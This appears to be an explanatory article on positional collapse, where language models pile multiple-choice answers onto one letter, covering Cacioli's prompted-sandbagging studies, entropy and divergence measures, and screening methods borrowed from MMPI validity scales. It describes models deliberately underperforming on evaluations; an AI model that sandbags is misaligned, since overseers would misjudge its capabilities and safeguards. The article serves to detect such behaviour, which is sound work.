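# Positional collapse in multiple-choice answering: what the spread of a language model's answer letters shows

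## Why can a test score hide that a model ignored the questions?

Positional collapse occurs when most of a language model's answers on a multiple-choice test land on one letter or a few letters, with little relation to what the questions ask. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the test format doesn't prevent it from writing "C" two thousand times in a row. Every C is a valid answer, and some will be right because C is the correct letter for some of the questions. The result is an ordinary-looking low score, and an evaluator who looks only at the score will probably conclude that the test was hard for the model.

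Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, introduced the term "positional collapse" and the diagnosis in April 2026 in three preregistered studies, whose hypotheses and analysis plan were filed before the data came in: *Below-Chance Blindness*, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* and *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*. They compare how small models answer normally with how the same models answer when told to do badly. The studies follow earlier research on position bias, which is any tendency for the place or letter of an option to affect whether a model chooses it. An early example is *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023). *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026)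 still found the bias in small models, but much less of it in the largest ones. Cacioli's models have between roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

### How a model takes a multiple-choice test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. The best-known multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many come from practice papers for real exams. Each question has four options labelled A to D, one of which counts as correct.

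The evaluator puts the question and its options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:". A script then extracts a letter from the model's response and compares it with the correct letter. Accuracy is the fraction of items on which the two letters match, and nothing else about the response affects the score.

There are several ways to extract a model's answer letter. Hendrycks and colleagues took whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" the model gave the highest probability as the next token, so the model did not have to write anything. Zheng and colleagues did the same for open models, calling it the mainstream practice, but one commercial model returned only text, so they took the first token it generated. With instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, researchers can also let the model write a reply and look for the answer in the text. That answer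 may differ from the one read from the first token, and *Look at the Text* (2024) compares how stable each method's answers are when the options change places.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. (Evaluators get this by setting a parameter called temperature to 0.) Cacioli used greedy decoding for the main runs, with an instruction to respond with "a single letter (A through J)" and no explanation. This is a sensible choice for reproducibility, but it can make a mild preference for one letter look like a total one. Suppose a model gives the letter E a probability of 30% on every question, and each other letter less. It would answer E on about three questions in ten if the evaluator sampled from those probabilities, but on every question under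 greedy decoding.

Chance accuracy is the score expected from uniform random guessing, or one divided by the number of options. On MMLU it is 25%, and people compare low scores with it. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the three smaller versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, the models averaged 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. They called this near-random accuracy, which describes the scores fairly but doesn't show how the models arrived at them. A model could get such a score by spreading its answers across all the letters or by giving the same letter every time.

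By early 2024 the strongest models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. It has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options per question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and human experts removed any that turned out to be defensible answers, so only 83% of the questions have all ten options and the average is 9.47. Wang, Ma and colleagues added options partly because they suspected that models with only three wrong options to rule out could pick the right one without understanding why it was right. Chance accuracy falls to 10% with ten options. Cacioli's experiments use only the ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, so the answer letters run from A to J.

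In MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues let the model reason first, then use a script to search its text for a phrase such as "answer is (B)". If two searches fail, the script picks an option at random. This does little harm to the accuracy score, but it adds letters the model never wrote to the answer counts. Because those letters are spread evenly across the options, enough of them would make a lopsided distribution look more balanced than it is.

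### Three respondents and two scores

Suppose a 20-item test has four options per item and a balanced key, with A, B, C and D each correct five times. One respondent knows the answers to half the items and guesses on the rest. Another guesses on all 20, choosing each letter with equal probability. A third always writes C without reading the questions.

| Respondent | Correct answers | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
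|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows half, guesses the rest | 12.5 on average | 62.5% | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Guesses everything | 5 on average | 25% | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Always writes C | exactly 5 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

On a 20-question test with four options per question, a respondent who knows half the answers gets ten points for them and, on average, another 2.5 from guessing the rest. A respondent who guesses every answer averages 5. The guesser's score will be between 3 and 7 about four times in five, and will reach 12 or more only about once in a thousand tests. Accuracy therefore separates these two respondents well here.

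The score fails to distinguish a respondent who always writes C from one who guesses at random. The first gets exactly five right because the key contains exactly five Cs, and five is also the guesser's average. A longer test, if anything, makes the two scores more alike. With 2,000 items, the guesser's score will nearly always fall within two percentage points of 25%, while the respondent who always writes C will still score exactly 25%.

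The letter counts settle it at a glance. A guesser's sheet might have 4 As, 6 Bs, 3 Cs and 7 Ds. The probability that uniform guessing produces 20 Cs is one quarter multiplied by itself 20 times, or about one in a trillion. On the other hand, the counts are useless for telling the guesser from the respondent who knows half the answers, since both sheets have around five of everything. So the evaluator needs the counts as well as the accuracy. (Normalised entropy condenses the counts into one number, which is 1 for an even spread and 0 for a single letter.)

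Strictly speaking, a page of random letters contains no more information about a respondent's knowledge than a page of Cs, since someone who knew every answer could still choose letters by rolling a die. But an honest attempt by a respondent who knows nothing should produce roughly that pattern, scattered letters and a score near chance, so it is at least natural to conclude that the model can't do the task. An honest attempt doesn't usually produce twenty Cs. A respondent who gives them may know none of the answers or all of them, so the evaluator has a reason to hesitate before recording 25% as a measure of ability.

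Real models rarely sit at either extreme. They commonly lean towards one letter, which is much milder than collapse. Zheng and colleagues gave LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter. It chose A on 34.6% of them, B on 27.3%, C on 22.3% and D on 15.8%, which is far too uneven to be luck. Yet the same model scored 53.1% on MMLU, more than twice chance, so its answers must have depended on the questions to a considerable degree.

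### Shortcuts, sandbagging and collapse

Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a simple rule that a model learns in place of the intended skill. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them would work on photos of cows in fields but fail on a photo of a cow on a beach.

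Always writing C is an awkward fit for this definition, since it doesn't do well on the benchmark. It makes more sense as a shortcut when the instruction asks for something other than a high score. It fully satisfies an instruction to answer with a single letter, and works rather well for an instruction to do badly. A model that normally gets 40% on a ten-option test would drop to about 10% by repeating one letter, if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, and it could do so without processing any of the questions. Cacioli uses "shortcut" in this wider sense, for a way of satisfying an instruction that bypasses the content of the questions.

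Sandbagging is the deliberate suppression of capability on an evaluation. When companies or governments decide on safeguards by testing what a model can do, a model that holds back will look less capable, and presumably less dangerous, than it is. The word "deliberate" raises hard questions about what goes on inside a model, but most of them don't arise in these experiments, because the prompt openly tells the model to underperform. How the model does so remains an open question. It could work out the right answer and choose another, or it could skip the question and fall back on a letter it tends to pick.

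Positional collapse is the visible result of that second route. The model's answers gather on one letter or a few, making the letter distribution much less even than in a comparison set, usually the same model's answers under a normal prompt. In the usual format, the third option is always labeled C, so a preference for the third position produces the same answers as a preference for the letter C, and the term covers both.

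### Checking the answers before reading the score

Psychologists had to deal with people who fill in forms without reading them long before anybody tested a language model. Their standard example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long list of statements that test takers mark true or false about themselves, which was developed to help diagnose hospital patients. Its 1989 revision added two scales to identify people who answered at random or gave a fixed response regardless of the statement (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020, *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation*).

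The MMPI-2's VRIN and TRIN scales both detect contradictory answers, according to *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), a set of training slides from the test's publisher, University of Minnesota Press. VRIN measures random responding with 47 pairs of items that have similar or opposite content. TRIN measures fixed responding with 20 pairs that have opposite content, such as "I sleep soundly" and "I lie awake most nights". A person might answer "true" to both by accident, but someone who marks "true" throughout the test will do so on pair after pair, which raises the TRIN score. Scores are standardised so that 50 is the average. According to the slides, a TRIN score above 80 is a sign of a fixed response set, and a VRIN score above 80 makes the whole profile uninterpretable. Above that level, the answers can't be used to judge how depressed the person is.

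Researchers apply the same rule to their data. *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration*, a study of patients at a clinic, discarded the remaining MMPI results of anyone whose answers looked random or fixed. *MMPI analysis of 12345 convenience hotline operators* tested the staff of a city's government hotline and excluded questionnaires with missing items or with "agree" ticked on every line, a pattern much like a model writing C 20 times.

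The slides from University of Minnesota Press also separate invalid answers by whether they depend on the test's content. Blank, random and fixed answers don't, but faking illness does, because the faker has to understand each statement to see which answer looks worse. Positional collapse is like ticking "agree" on every line, even though one would naturally group sandbagging with faking. An evaluator who looks only for clever wrong answers could miss positional collapse.

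Cacioli applies the clinical routine to model evaluation under the motto "screen before you interpret". The phrase comes from *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), a companion paper on models' confidence in their own answers, which argues that the parallel is structural, not psychological. A random number generator that gave the same output 95% of the time would also fail the check, although it has no psychology. This seems right, because the check measures whether the answers vary with the items, which can be done for any source of answers.

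The MMPI needs contradictory pairs because an honest person might truthfully answer "true" to most of its statements. A benchmark with a balanced key doesn't need them, because a respondent who knew everything would use all the letters equally often, so a concentration of answers on one letter is suspicious by itself. But clinicians have decades of norms for judging how unusual an MMPI score is, and letter counts have no such norms. Cacioli acknowledges that the rate of false alarms is unknown, and that other high-pressure prompts might also push a model towards one letter without any sandbagging. Discarding all of a model's answers may also be too harsh. In the third of the April studies, some models put more than half their answers on a single letter, but their accuracy still tracked the questions' difficulty.

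## How is the concentration of answers on one letter measured?

The response-position distribution lists the share of answers at each letter, which is the number of answers at that letter divided by the total number of answers. Every measure of concentration is calculated from these shares. For a test with k options per question, the shares are p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, and they add up to 1.

The simplest measure is modal concentration, the share of answers that go to the most used letter. Cacioli also reports top-3 concentration, the sum of the three largest shares, which helps when a model settles on a cluster of letters. In the option-order study, Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform, and it answered E on 51.2% of the questions, F on 17.2% and G on 12.1%. Its modal concentration was therefore 51.2% and its top-3 concentration 80.5%, compared with 10% and 30% for an even spread over ten letters.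 Top-3 concentration is close to useless on a four-option test, because an even spread already gives 75%.

### Normalised entropy

Entropy takes all the shares into account. The Shannon entropy of the distribution is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an unused letter adds nothing. It is the average surprise at seeing the next letter. A letter that turns up once in a hundred answers has a surprise of ln 100, or about 4.6, and a letter that turns up every time has none. H is largest when every share is 1/k, and its value is then ln k. Dividing by that maximum puts every test on the same scale:

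normalised entropy = H / ln k

H is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. The base does not affect the normalised figure, because it cancels in the division.

The guesser's 20 answers were 4 As, 6 Bs, 3 Cs and 7 Ds, so the shares are 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35. The four terms of the sum are 0.322, 0.361, 0.285 and 0.367, which add up to 1.335. Dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives a normalised entropy of 0.963.

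Subtracting normalised entropy from 1 gives a measure of how far the answers are from an even spread. This measure is a rescaled Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions p and q by multiplying each pᵢ by ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) and adding up the results. If q is the even spread, every qᵢ is 1/k, so each logarithm becomes ln k + ln pᵢ and the sum is ln k − H. Dividing this by ln k, its largest possible value, gives 1 − H/ln k. The guesser's normalised entropy of 0.963 therefore means that the divergence from an even spread is 3.7% of its maximum.

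Normalised entropy values near 1 can be misleading, because a model can score close to 1 while clearly favouring some letters. When the shares are close to even, the shortfall from 1 is roughly k/(2 ln k) times the sum of the squared differences between each share and 1/k. Because the differences are squared, halving them cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B chose A more than twice as often as D, yet its normalised entropy was 0.972.

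### The letters behind a score of 22.97%

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, describe near-total collapse in a model that had not been told to underperform. They compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 752 million parameters, by restricting each weight in its linear layers to one of three values. They trained the model on 72.4 million tokens during the conversion and named the result Cloe. They compared Cloe with the uncompressed original, which they call the teacher.

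Cloe answered A on 13,852 of the 14,042 test questions of MMLU. The researchers counted the letters after its score of 22.97% had first looked like a catastrophic loss of ability. They also published the letter counts for the teacher and for Cloe after supervised fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Normalised entropy | Score | Score expected from the letter shares alone |
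|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloe before fine-tuning | 13,852 | 113 | 14 | 63 | 0.06 | 22.97% | 22.9% |
| Cloe after fine-tuning | 6,801 | 2,505 | 1,248 | 3,488 | 0.88 | 24.31% | 24.4% |
| Teacher | 301 | 2,914 | 2,524 | 8,303 | 0.74 | 44.72% | 26.1% |

The counts and scores come from Malik and colleagues, and the entropies and expected scores are calculated from them. For Cloe before fine-tuning, the four terms of H are 0.013, 0.039, 0.007 and 0.024, which add up to 0.083. Dividing by 1.386 gives 0.06.

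Cloe's score of 22.97% is almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering A. Zheng and colleagues give the key shares for MMLU as 22.9% for A, 24.7% for B, 25.5% for C and 26.9% for D. Only 190 of Cloe's answers were something other than A, so its score could not have been far from 22.9%. If all 190 had been correct, the score would have been about 24.3%, and if all of them had fallen on questions where A was correct, it would have been about 21.5%.

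The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to the other two models. Each value is the score expected if a model's letters had no connection to the questions, found by multiplying each letter's share of the answers by its share of the key and adding the products. After fine-tuning, Cloe scored 24.31% against an expected 24.4%. Its answers were now spread over all four letters, with an entropy of 0.88, but were no better than before. The teacher scored 44.72% against an expected 26.1%, although it put 59% of its answers on D.

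So the teacher's answers are more concentrated than those of the fine-tuned Cloe, although the teacher has far more knowledge. An evaluator who ranked the two by entropy would trust the one with less knowledge.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether Cloe still had the knowledge internally but failed to express it as a letter. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct letter from the model's final-layer activations. They trained it on 8,000 MMLU training questions and tested it on all 14,042 test questions. The probe got 43.76% for the teacher, 26.68% for Cloe before fine-tuning and 26.19% after. They compare these figures with chance at 25%, but always predicting D would get 26.9%, more than either Cloe score, so the probe detected no usable knowledge in Cloe. The probe also passed a check on artificial data, recovering every answer when the data contained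 it and about a quarter when they didn't. A linear probe on one layer can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form. Still, its accuracy on the teacher nearly matched that of the teacher's own answers, which suggests that it would have detected much of any knowledge Cloe had left.

The score provided no evidence that Cloe had lost most of its MMLU knowledge, though that conclusion was probably right. The researchers stopped scoring letters and instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option.

 

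On MMLU, though, the teacher scored 27.0% on the new measure, against 44.72% by letter. The new measure therefore seems to miss knowledge that scoring by letter detected, even though the teacher's letters were unevenly distributed.

### When the measures disagree

A common alternative to entropy is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 when every answer is the same letter and 1/k when answers are spread evenly over k letters. It is called the Simpson index in ecology and the Herfindahl index in economics. The index carries the same information as entropy when the spread is close to even, as the approximation with squared differences shows. The two measures can rank distributions in opposite orders when the spread is less even.

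Entropy and the sum of squared shares can rank two sets of answers differently by concentration. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) show this in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, using the wrong answers that a class gives to a single question. Suppose 14 students answer one question wrongly and split 11, 1, 1 and 1 over the four wrong options, while 12 students answer another wrongly and split 7 and 5 over two options. Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally popular options that would have the same entropy. It is 2.13 for the first question and 1.97 for the second, so by entropy the answers to the first are more scattered. The sums of squared shares are 0.63 and 0.51, so by that measure the answers to the first are more concentrated.

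Diener and colleagues explain that a sum of squares responds most to the size of the largest group, while entropy responds more to how many different answers are used. They prefer entropy for teaching, because teachers want to know how many separate errors to address. But they concede that the sum of squares is more useful for finding out whether one wrong answer dominates, which is closer to the problem of a model that keeps writing C.

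Entropy and modal concentration disagree in the same way in Cacioli's instruction study. Llama-3.1-8B, when instructed to sandbag, put 64.3% of its answers on one letter and had an entropy of 0.597. Llama-3-8B, when instructed to imitate lower ability, put only 53.3% on one letter but had a lower entropy, 0.530, because the rest of its answers fell on fewer letters. Both rankings are valid, so it makes sense to report both numbers.

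### How much entropy a modal share allows

The two measures do constrain each other. Suppose the most used letter has a share m. Part of the entropy comes from whether an answer is that letter or another one. The remainder comes from which other letter it is, and this part is largest when the other k − 1 letters share the remaining answers equally. The highest possible entropy is therefore

H_max = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + (1 − m) ln(k − 1)

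This is a case of Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain a quantity can be when someone can guess it with a given error rate. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the general form. Here the guess is always the modal letter, and it is wrong with probability 1 − m. Sakai and Iwata (2016), in *Extremal Relations Between Shannon Entropy and ℓα-Norm*, describe the distributions at both extremes. Entropy is lowest when as many letters as possible have the full share m and one more letter takes what is left. Dividing by ln k gives these ranges:

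| Modal share | Normalised entropy with 4 options | Normalised entropy with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.761 to 0.961 | 0.458 to 0.865 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 to 0.896 | 0.301 to 0.778 |
| 0.75 | 0.406 to 0.604 | 0.244 to 0.483 |
| 0.90 | 0.234 to 0.314 | 0.141 to 0.237 |

The top row matters for the screen that Cacioli used in the instruction study, which flags an answer sheet when entropy is below 0.90 and modal concentration is above 0.40. With ten options, modal concentration above 0.40 forces entropy below about 0.865, so any sheet that meets the modal condition also meets the entropy condition, and the screen tests only modal concentration. This follows from the published thresholds by arithmetic and is not a finding of Cacioli's. If the screen required either condition instead of both, it would test only entropy.

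The later screen would not flag the collapse that started this line of research, because no letter reached 40% of the answers. In the pilot study, Cacioli found that when the prompt told Llama-3-8B to underperform, the entropy of its answer letters fell from 0.977 to 0.793, with 31.8% of its answers on E and 26.1% on F.

With a modal-share threshold of 0.40 and an entropy threshold of 0.90, the entropy condition is redundant on tests with seven or more options. On a four-option test, it can still exclude answer distributions that meet the modal-share threshold, because a modal share of 0.40 allows entropy as high as 0.961. It becomes redundant there only when the modal share reaches about 0.495. An evaluator who moves the same thresholds from MMLU-Pro to MMLU is therefore using a different screen, since the entropy condition affects the result only on MMLU.

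### Comparing two answer sheets

Often the evaluator wants to know how much a model's letters changed between two prompts. Total variation distance (TVD) is the easiest measure to interpret. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares and halves the result:

TVD = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

TVD is the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change letter to turn one distribution into the other. Between Cloe's two answer sheets, the count of As fell by 7,051 and the count of every other letter rose, so the TVD is 7,051/14,042, or 0.50. Some papers use the full sum of differences instead of half. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), which examines where models put the correct answer when they write questions, measures the distance from an even spread this way. With four options, the maximum is 1.5, twice the maximum TVD of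 0.75.

Comparing a model's answers with the key in this way also gives an upper limit on accuracy. If the model uses a letter more often than the key does, the extra answers must be wrong, so the highest possible score is 1 minus the TVD between answers and key. For Cloe's teacher the TVD is about 0.32, so its surplus of Ds limited its accuracy to about 68%, regardless of its knowledge.

KL divergence can compare two sheets as well, but it becomes infinite if the second sheet never uses a letter that appears in the first. This is a real problem with collapsed sheets. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids it by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

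JS = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693 nats, when they share no letters. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that its square root is a true distance, so the distance from p to r is never more than the distance from p to q plus the distance from q to r. The divergence itself lacks this property. The lectures also prove that the divergence is at least TVD²/2 and at most TVD × ln 2, where TVD is the total variation distance.

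These limits expose a mix-up in the published figures. Both of Cacioli's later studies report a "JS divergence" next to a TVD, for the same model and the same 2,000 questions:

| Comparison for Llama-3-8B | Reported JS | TVD | Possible divergence (nats) | Possible square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and sandbagging, option-order study | 0.386 | 0.481 | 0.116 to 0.333 | 0.340 to 0.577 |
| Sandbagging before and after moving the options | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.0003 to 0.017 | 0.018 to 0.132 |
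| Honest and sandbagging, instruction study | 0.140 | 0.466 | 0.109 to 0.323 | 0.330 to 0.568 |

The two figures from the option-order study are too large to be divergences in nats, but they fit as square roots of divergences. Measuring in bits would make 0.386 possible as a divergence, but 0.027 would still be too large. The figure from the instruction study fits only as a divergence. The difference probably comes from the software. SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, has a function named after Jensen and Shannon that returns the square root of the divergence.

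The sandbagging instruction had nearly the same effect in both studies. The first study's 0.386 is the square root of a divergence, and squaring it gives 0.149, close to the later study's 0.140. Comparing 0.386 directly with 0.140 makes the later effect look much smaller. The same mix-up affects Cacioli's statement that moving the options changed the distribution about 14 times less than the instruction did. The 14 is the ratio of the square roots, while the ratio of the divergences is about 200 and the ratio of the TVDs is 19. All three ratios support the claim that moving the options hardly mattered, but there is no particular reason to prefer 14.

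Cacioli also reports a correlation of 0.9994 between the letter shares before and after the options moved. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Cacioli notes, a few heavily used letters can produce a high correlation. Correlation also can't detect a change in the strength of the preference, which TVD can. For example, mixing a lopsided distribution with an even one weakens the preference but leaves its correlation with the original at exactly 1.

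### Measures that use the answer key

An uneven answer key can make correct answers look biased. If C were correct for 40% of the questions, a perfect respondent would choose C 40% of the time. MMLU's key is nearly even, so a perfect answer sheet would have an entropy of 0.999, but smaller tests or subsets can be much less balanced. One remedy is to compute the KL divergence against the key's spread of letters instead of an even spread. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports this quantity as "choice Kullback-Leibler divergence".

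Zheng and colleagues object to counting letters for the same reason and use recalls instead. The recall for A is the fraction of questions whose correct answer is A that the model gets right. They calculate the recall for each letter and take the standard deviation. A respondent who always writes A has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo's standard deviation on MMLU was 5.5 points. A perfect respondent and a uniform guesser would both be at or near 0, so this doesn't measure knowledge either. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* uses the same name for a formula based on the letter shares, not recalls.

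A model that ignores the content of the questions can still produce letter totals that match the answer key exactly, for example by answering A, B, C and D in rotation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that measures based on the key do not capture whether a model would choose the same option if the options were reordered. The paper describes an alternative, the fluctuation rate, which measures how often the answer changes when the options appear in reverse order. This requires running the test twice, whereas letter counts need only one run.

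### How many questions are enough?

A short test makes answers look more concentrated than they are. Even a uniform guesser will use some letters more than others by luck, and this unevenness lowers the measured entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a proof that entropy computed from observed shares is too low on average, by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats for N answers and k possible letters. The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back.

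With 2,000 ten-option questions, the shortfall is 9/4,000 nats, or about 0.001 after normalising, which is negligible. With 100 questions, it is about 0.02. With 20 questions, the approximation is rough, and an exact calculation gives the uniform guesser an average entropy of about 0.89, so a typical honest guesser would fall below Cacioli's threshold of 0.90.

Distances between answer sheets, by contrast, tend to come out too high, because two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. For two independent samples of 2,000 answers over ten letters, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence would typically be about 0.03, so sampling noise could produce a distance as large as Cacioli's 0.027 for the moved options. The two sheets weren't independent samples, because they used the same questions, but the comparison shows roughly how small the difference was.

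To test whether answers depart from an even spread by more than luck, an evaluator can use the likelihood-ratio test of uniformity, also known as the G-test. Its statistic is twice the number of answers times the KL divergence from uniform, so it follows directly from normalised entropy:

G = 2N × ln k × (1 − normalised entropy)

If every answer were an independent, uniform guess, G would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten options, it would exceed 16.9 about one time in twenty and 27.9 about one time in a thousand.

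In the option-order study, Llama-3-8B had an entropy of 0.972 when it answered the 2,000 questions normally. This gives a G of 2 × 2,000 × 2.303 × 0.028, or about 258, which is far too large to be due to chance. Phi-3.5-mini spread its answers the most evenly of the study's three models, with an entropy of 0.988, but its G is still about 111. With 2,000 questions, any entropy below about 0.998 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

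A significance test can't separate a collapsed sheet from a normal one here, because the normal sheets also differ significantly from uniform. The threshold of 0.90 is therefore a judgement about how much unevenness an evaluator is willing to tolerate. With only about 37 ten-option questions, however, uniform guessing would produce an entropy of 0.90 or lower about one time in twenty, so an evaluator would need more questions before drawing a conclusion from that value.

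## How does positional collapse differ from random guessing?

On a balanced test, a model that always answers E has the same expected score as one that guesses at random, but the two get different questions right. The guesser's correct answers can have any letter, while the other model is right only when the correct answer is E. An evaluator with the answer key can therefore check accuracy separately for each position of the correct answer, which adds information that neither the score nor the letter counts contain.

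### Five idealised respondents

The table gives the expected results of five simple respondents on a long test with ten options per question and a balanced key, so that each letter is correct 10% of the time. One of them writes E on a randomly chosen half of the questions and answers the rest normally, with an accuracy of 40%. (It knows a third of the answers and guesses the others.)

| Respondent | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Modal share | Accuracy when E is correct | Accuracy when another letter is correct |
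|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 100% | 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses uniformly | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers E | 10% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers E on half, normally on the rest | 25% | 0.73 | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| Knows every answer and picks a random wrong one | 0% | 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The entropy of the answer letters can't distinguish between someone who guesses at random, someone who knows every answer, and someone who knows every answer but deliberately picks wrong ones, because all three use the letters evenly.

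The last respondent would produce a different spread of letters if it chose its wrong answers another way. Suppose it writes F when E is correct and E otherwise. Its modal share is then 90% and its entropy 0.14, which looks like positional collapse, yet it still needs to know when the answer is E. Its accuracy of 0% on the questions where E is correct reveals this, because a respondent who ignored the questions and wrote E that often would get about 90% of those questions right.

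A model that is guessing need not choose each letter equally often. When Cacioli asked two small Llama models for a random letter without showing them a question, both answered E every time. A small model that answers E to every question under greedy decoding may therefore just be guessing.

### A fixed letter on some of the questions

Answering with a fixed letter on part of the test is probably the most useful of the five cases, since real models rarely collapse completely. Let q be the fraction of questions that get the fixed letter, s the key share at that letter, and a the model's normal accuracy. The fixed answers are right with probability s and the normal ones with probability a, so

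accuracy = q × s + (1 − q) × a

With q = 0.5, s = 0.1 and a = 0.4, this gives 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The loss compared with normal answering is q × (a − s), here 15 percentage points. If the share of correct answers at the repeated letter (s) exceeds the model's normal accuracy (a), as it can for a weak model, repeating the letter raises the score.

Accuracy also depends on where the correct answer is. When E is correct, all the fixed answers are right, along with 40% of the normal ones, which makes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. When another letter is correct, only the normal answers can be right, and accuracy is 20%. The gap of 50 points equals q. The letter counts give a second estimate. If the model normally uses E for a share r of its answers, its modal share becomes m = q + (1 − q) × r, which rearranges to

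q = (m − r) / (1 − r)

In this example, the second estimate is (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.5, which matches the first. If the two estimates differed widely in real data, the model would be doing something more complicated, such as spreading its default answers over several letters.

The accuracy formula assumes that the model falls back on E at random, regardless of whether it could otherwise answer the question correctly. The result depends heavily on this assumption, so the next table changes which questions receive the fallback answers while keeping the model and the number of fallback answers the same.

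| When the model falls back on E | Accuracy | Accuracy when E is correct | Accuracy when another letter is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when it doesn't know the answer | 40% | 85% | 35% |
| At random | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| On every question it could answer, and some others | 10% | 55% | 5% |

All three versions put 55% of their answers on E and have an entropy of 0.73. In the top row, the collapse doesn't lower accuracy, because E is as good as any other guess. In the bottom row, the model's answers no longer reflect any of its knowledge. These cases look the same in the letter counts and in the gap between the last two columns, which is 50 points in every row. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the accuracy, preferably alongside the same model's accuracy under a normal prompt.

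In the option-order study, Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform and found that its accuracy spiked to 72% when the correct answer was at its preferred position.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Response-position entropy measures how evenly a model's answers are spread across the letters over a whole test. It's easy to confuse with the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the letters on one question, which measures the model's uncertainty about that question. Agreement, a third measure, is the rate at which the model gives the same answer when given the same question twice.

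There is an exact relation between the two entropies if the evaluator samples each answer from the model's probabilities:

pooled entropy = average single-question entropy + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing the question helps to predict the letter. Pooled entropy is the single-question average plus mutual information, which can't be negative, so pooled entropy can't be lower than that average. Normalised pooled entropy is 1 both for someone who knows every answer on a balanced test and for a uniform guesser. For the person who knows the answers, the single-question average is 0 and mutual information is 1, because the question completely determines the letter. For the guesser, the average is 1 and mutual information is 0.

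Greedy decoding breaks this relation because the answers no longer follow the probabilities. If a model gives E a probability of 30% on every question and splits the rest equally among the other nine letters, its single-question entropy is 0.93, but it always answers E, so its pooled entropy is 0.

Agreement can mean choosing the same letter or choosing the same option. An evaluator can distinguish the two with a cyclic shift, which moves every option down the list by the same number of places and wraps the last ones round to the top. Someone who knows the answer will follow the option to its new letter, while a respondent who always writes E will now be choosing a different option.

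| Respondent, ten options | Pooled entropy | Single-question entropy | Same letter on a repeat | Same option after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers E | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Gives E 30%, greedy decoding | 0 | 0.93 | 100% | 0% |
| Gives E 30%, sampled answers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 14% | 10% |
| Always picks the longest option | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

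The figures for the longest option assume that each question has a single longest option and that this option appears at each letter equally often. Repeating a question under greedy decoding gives no new information.

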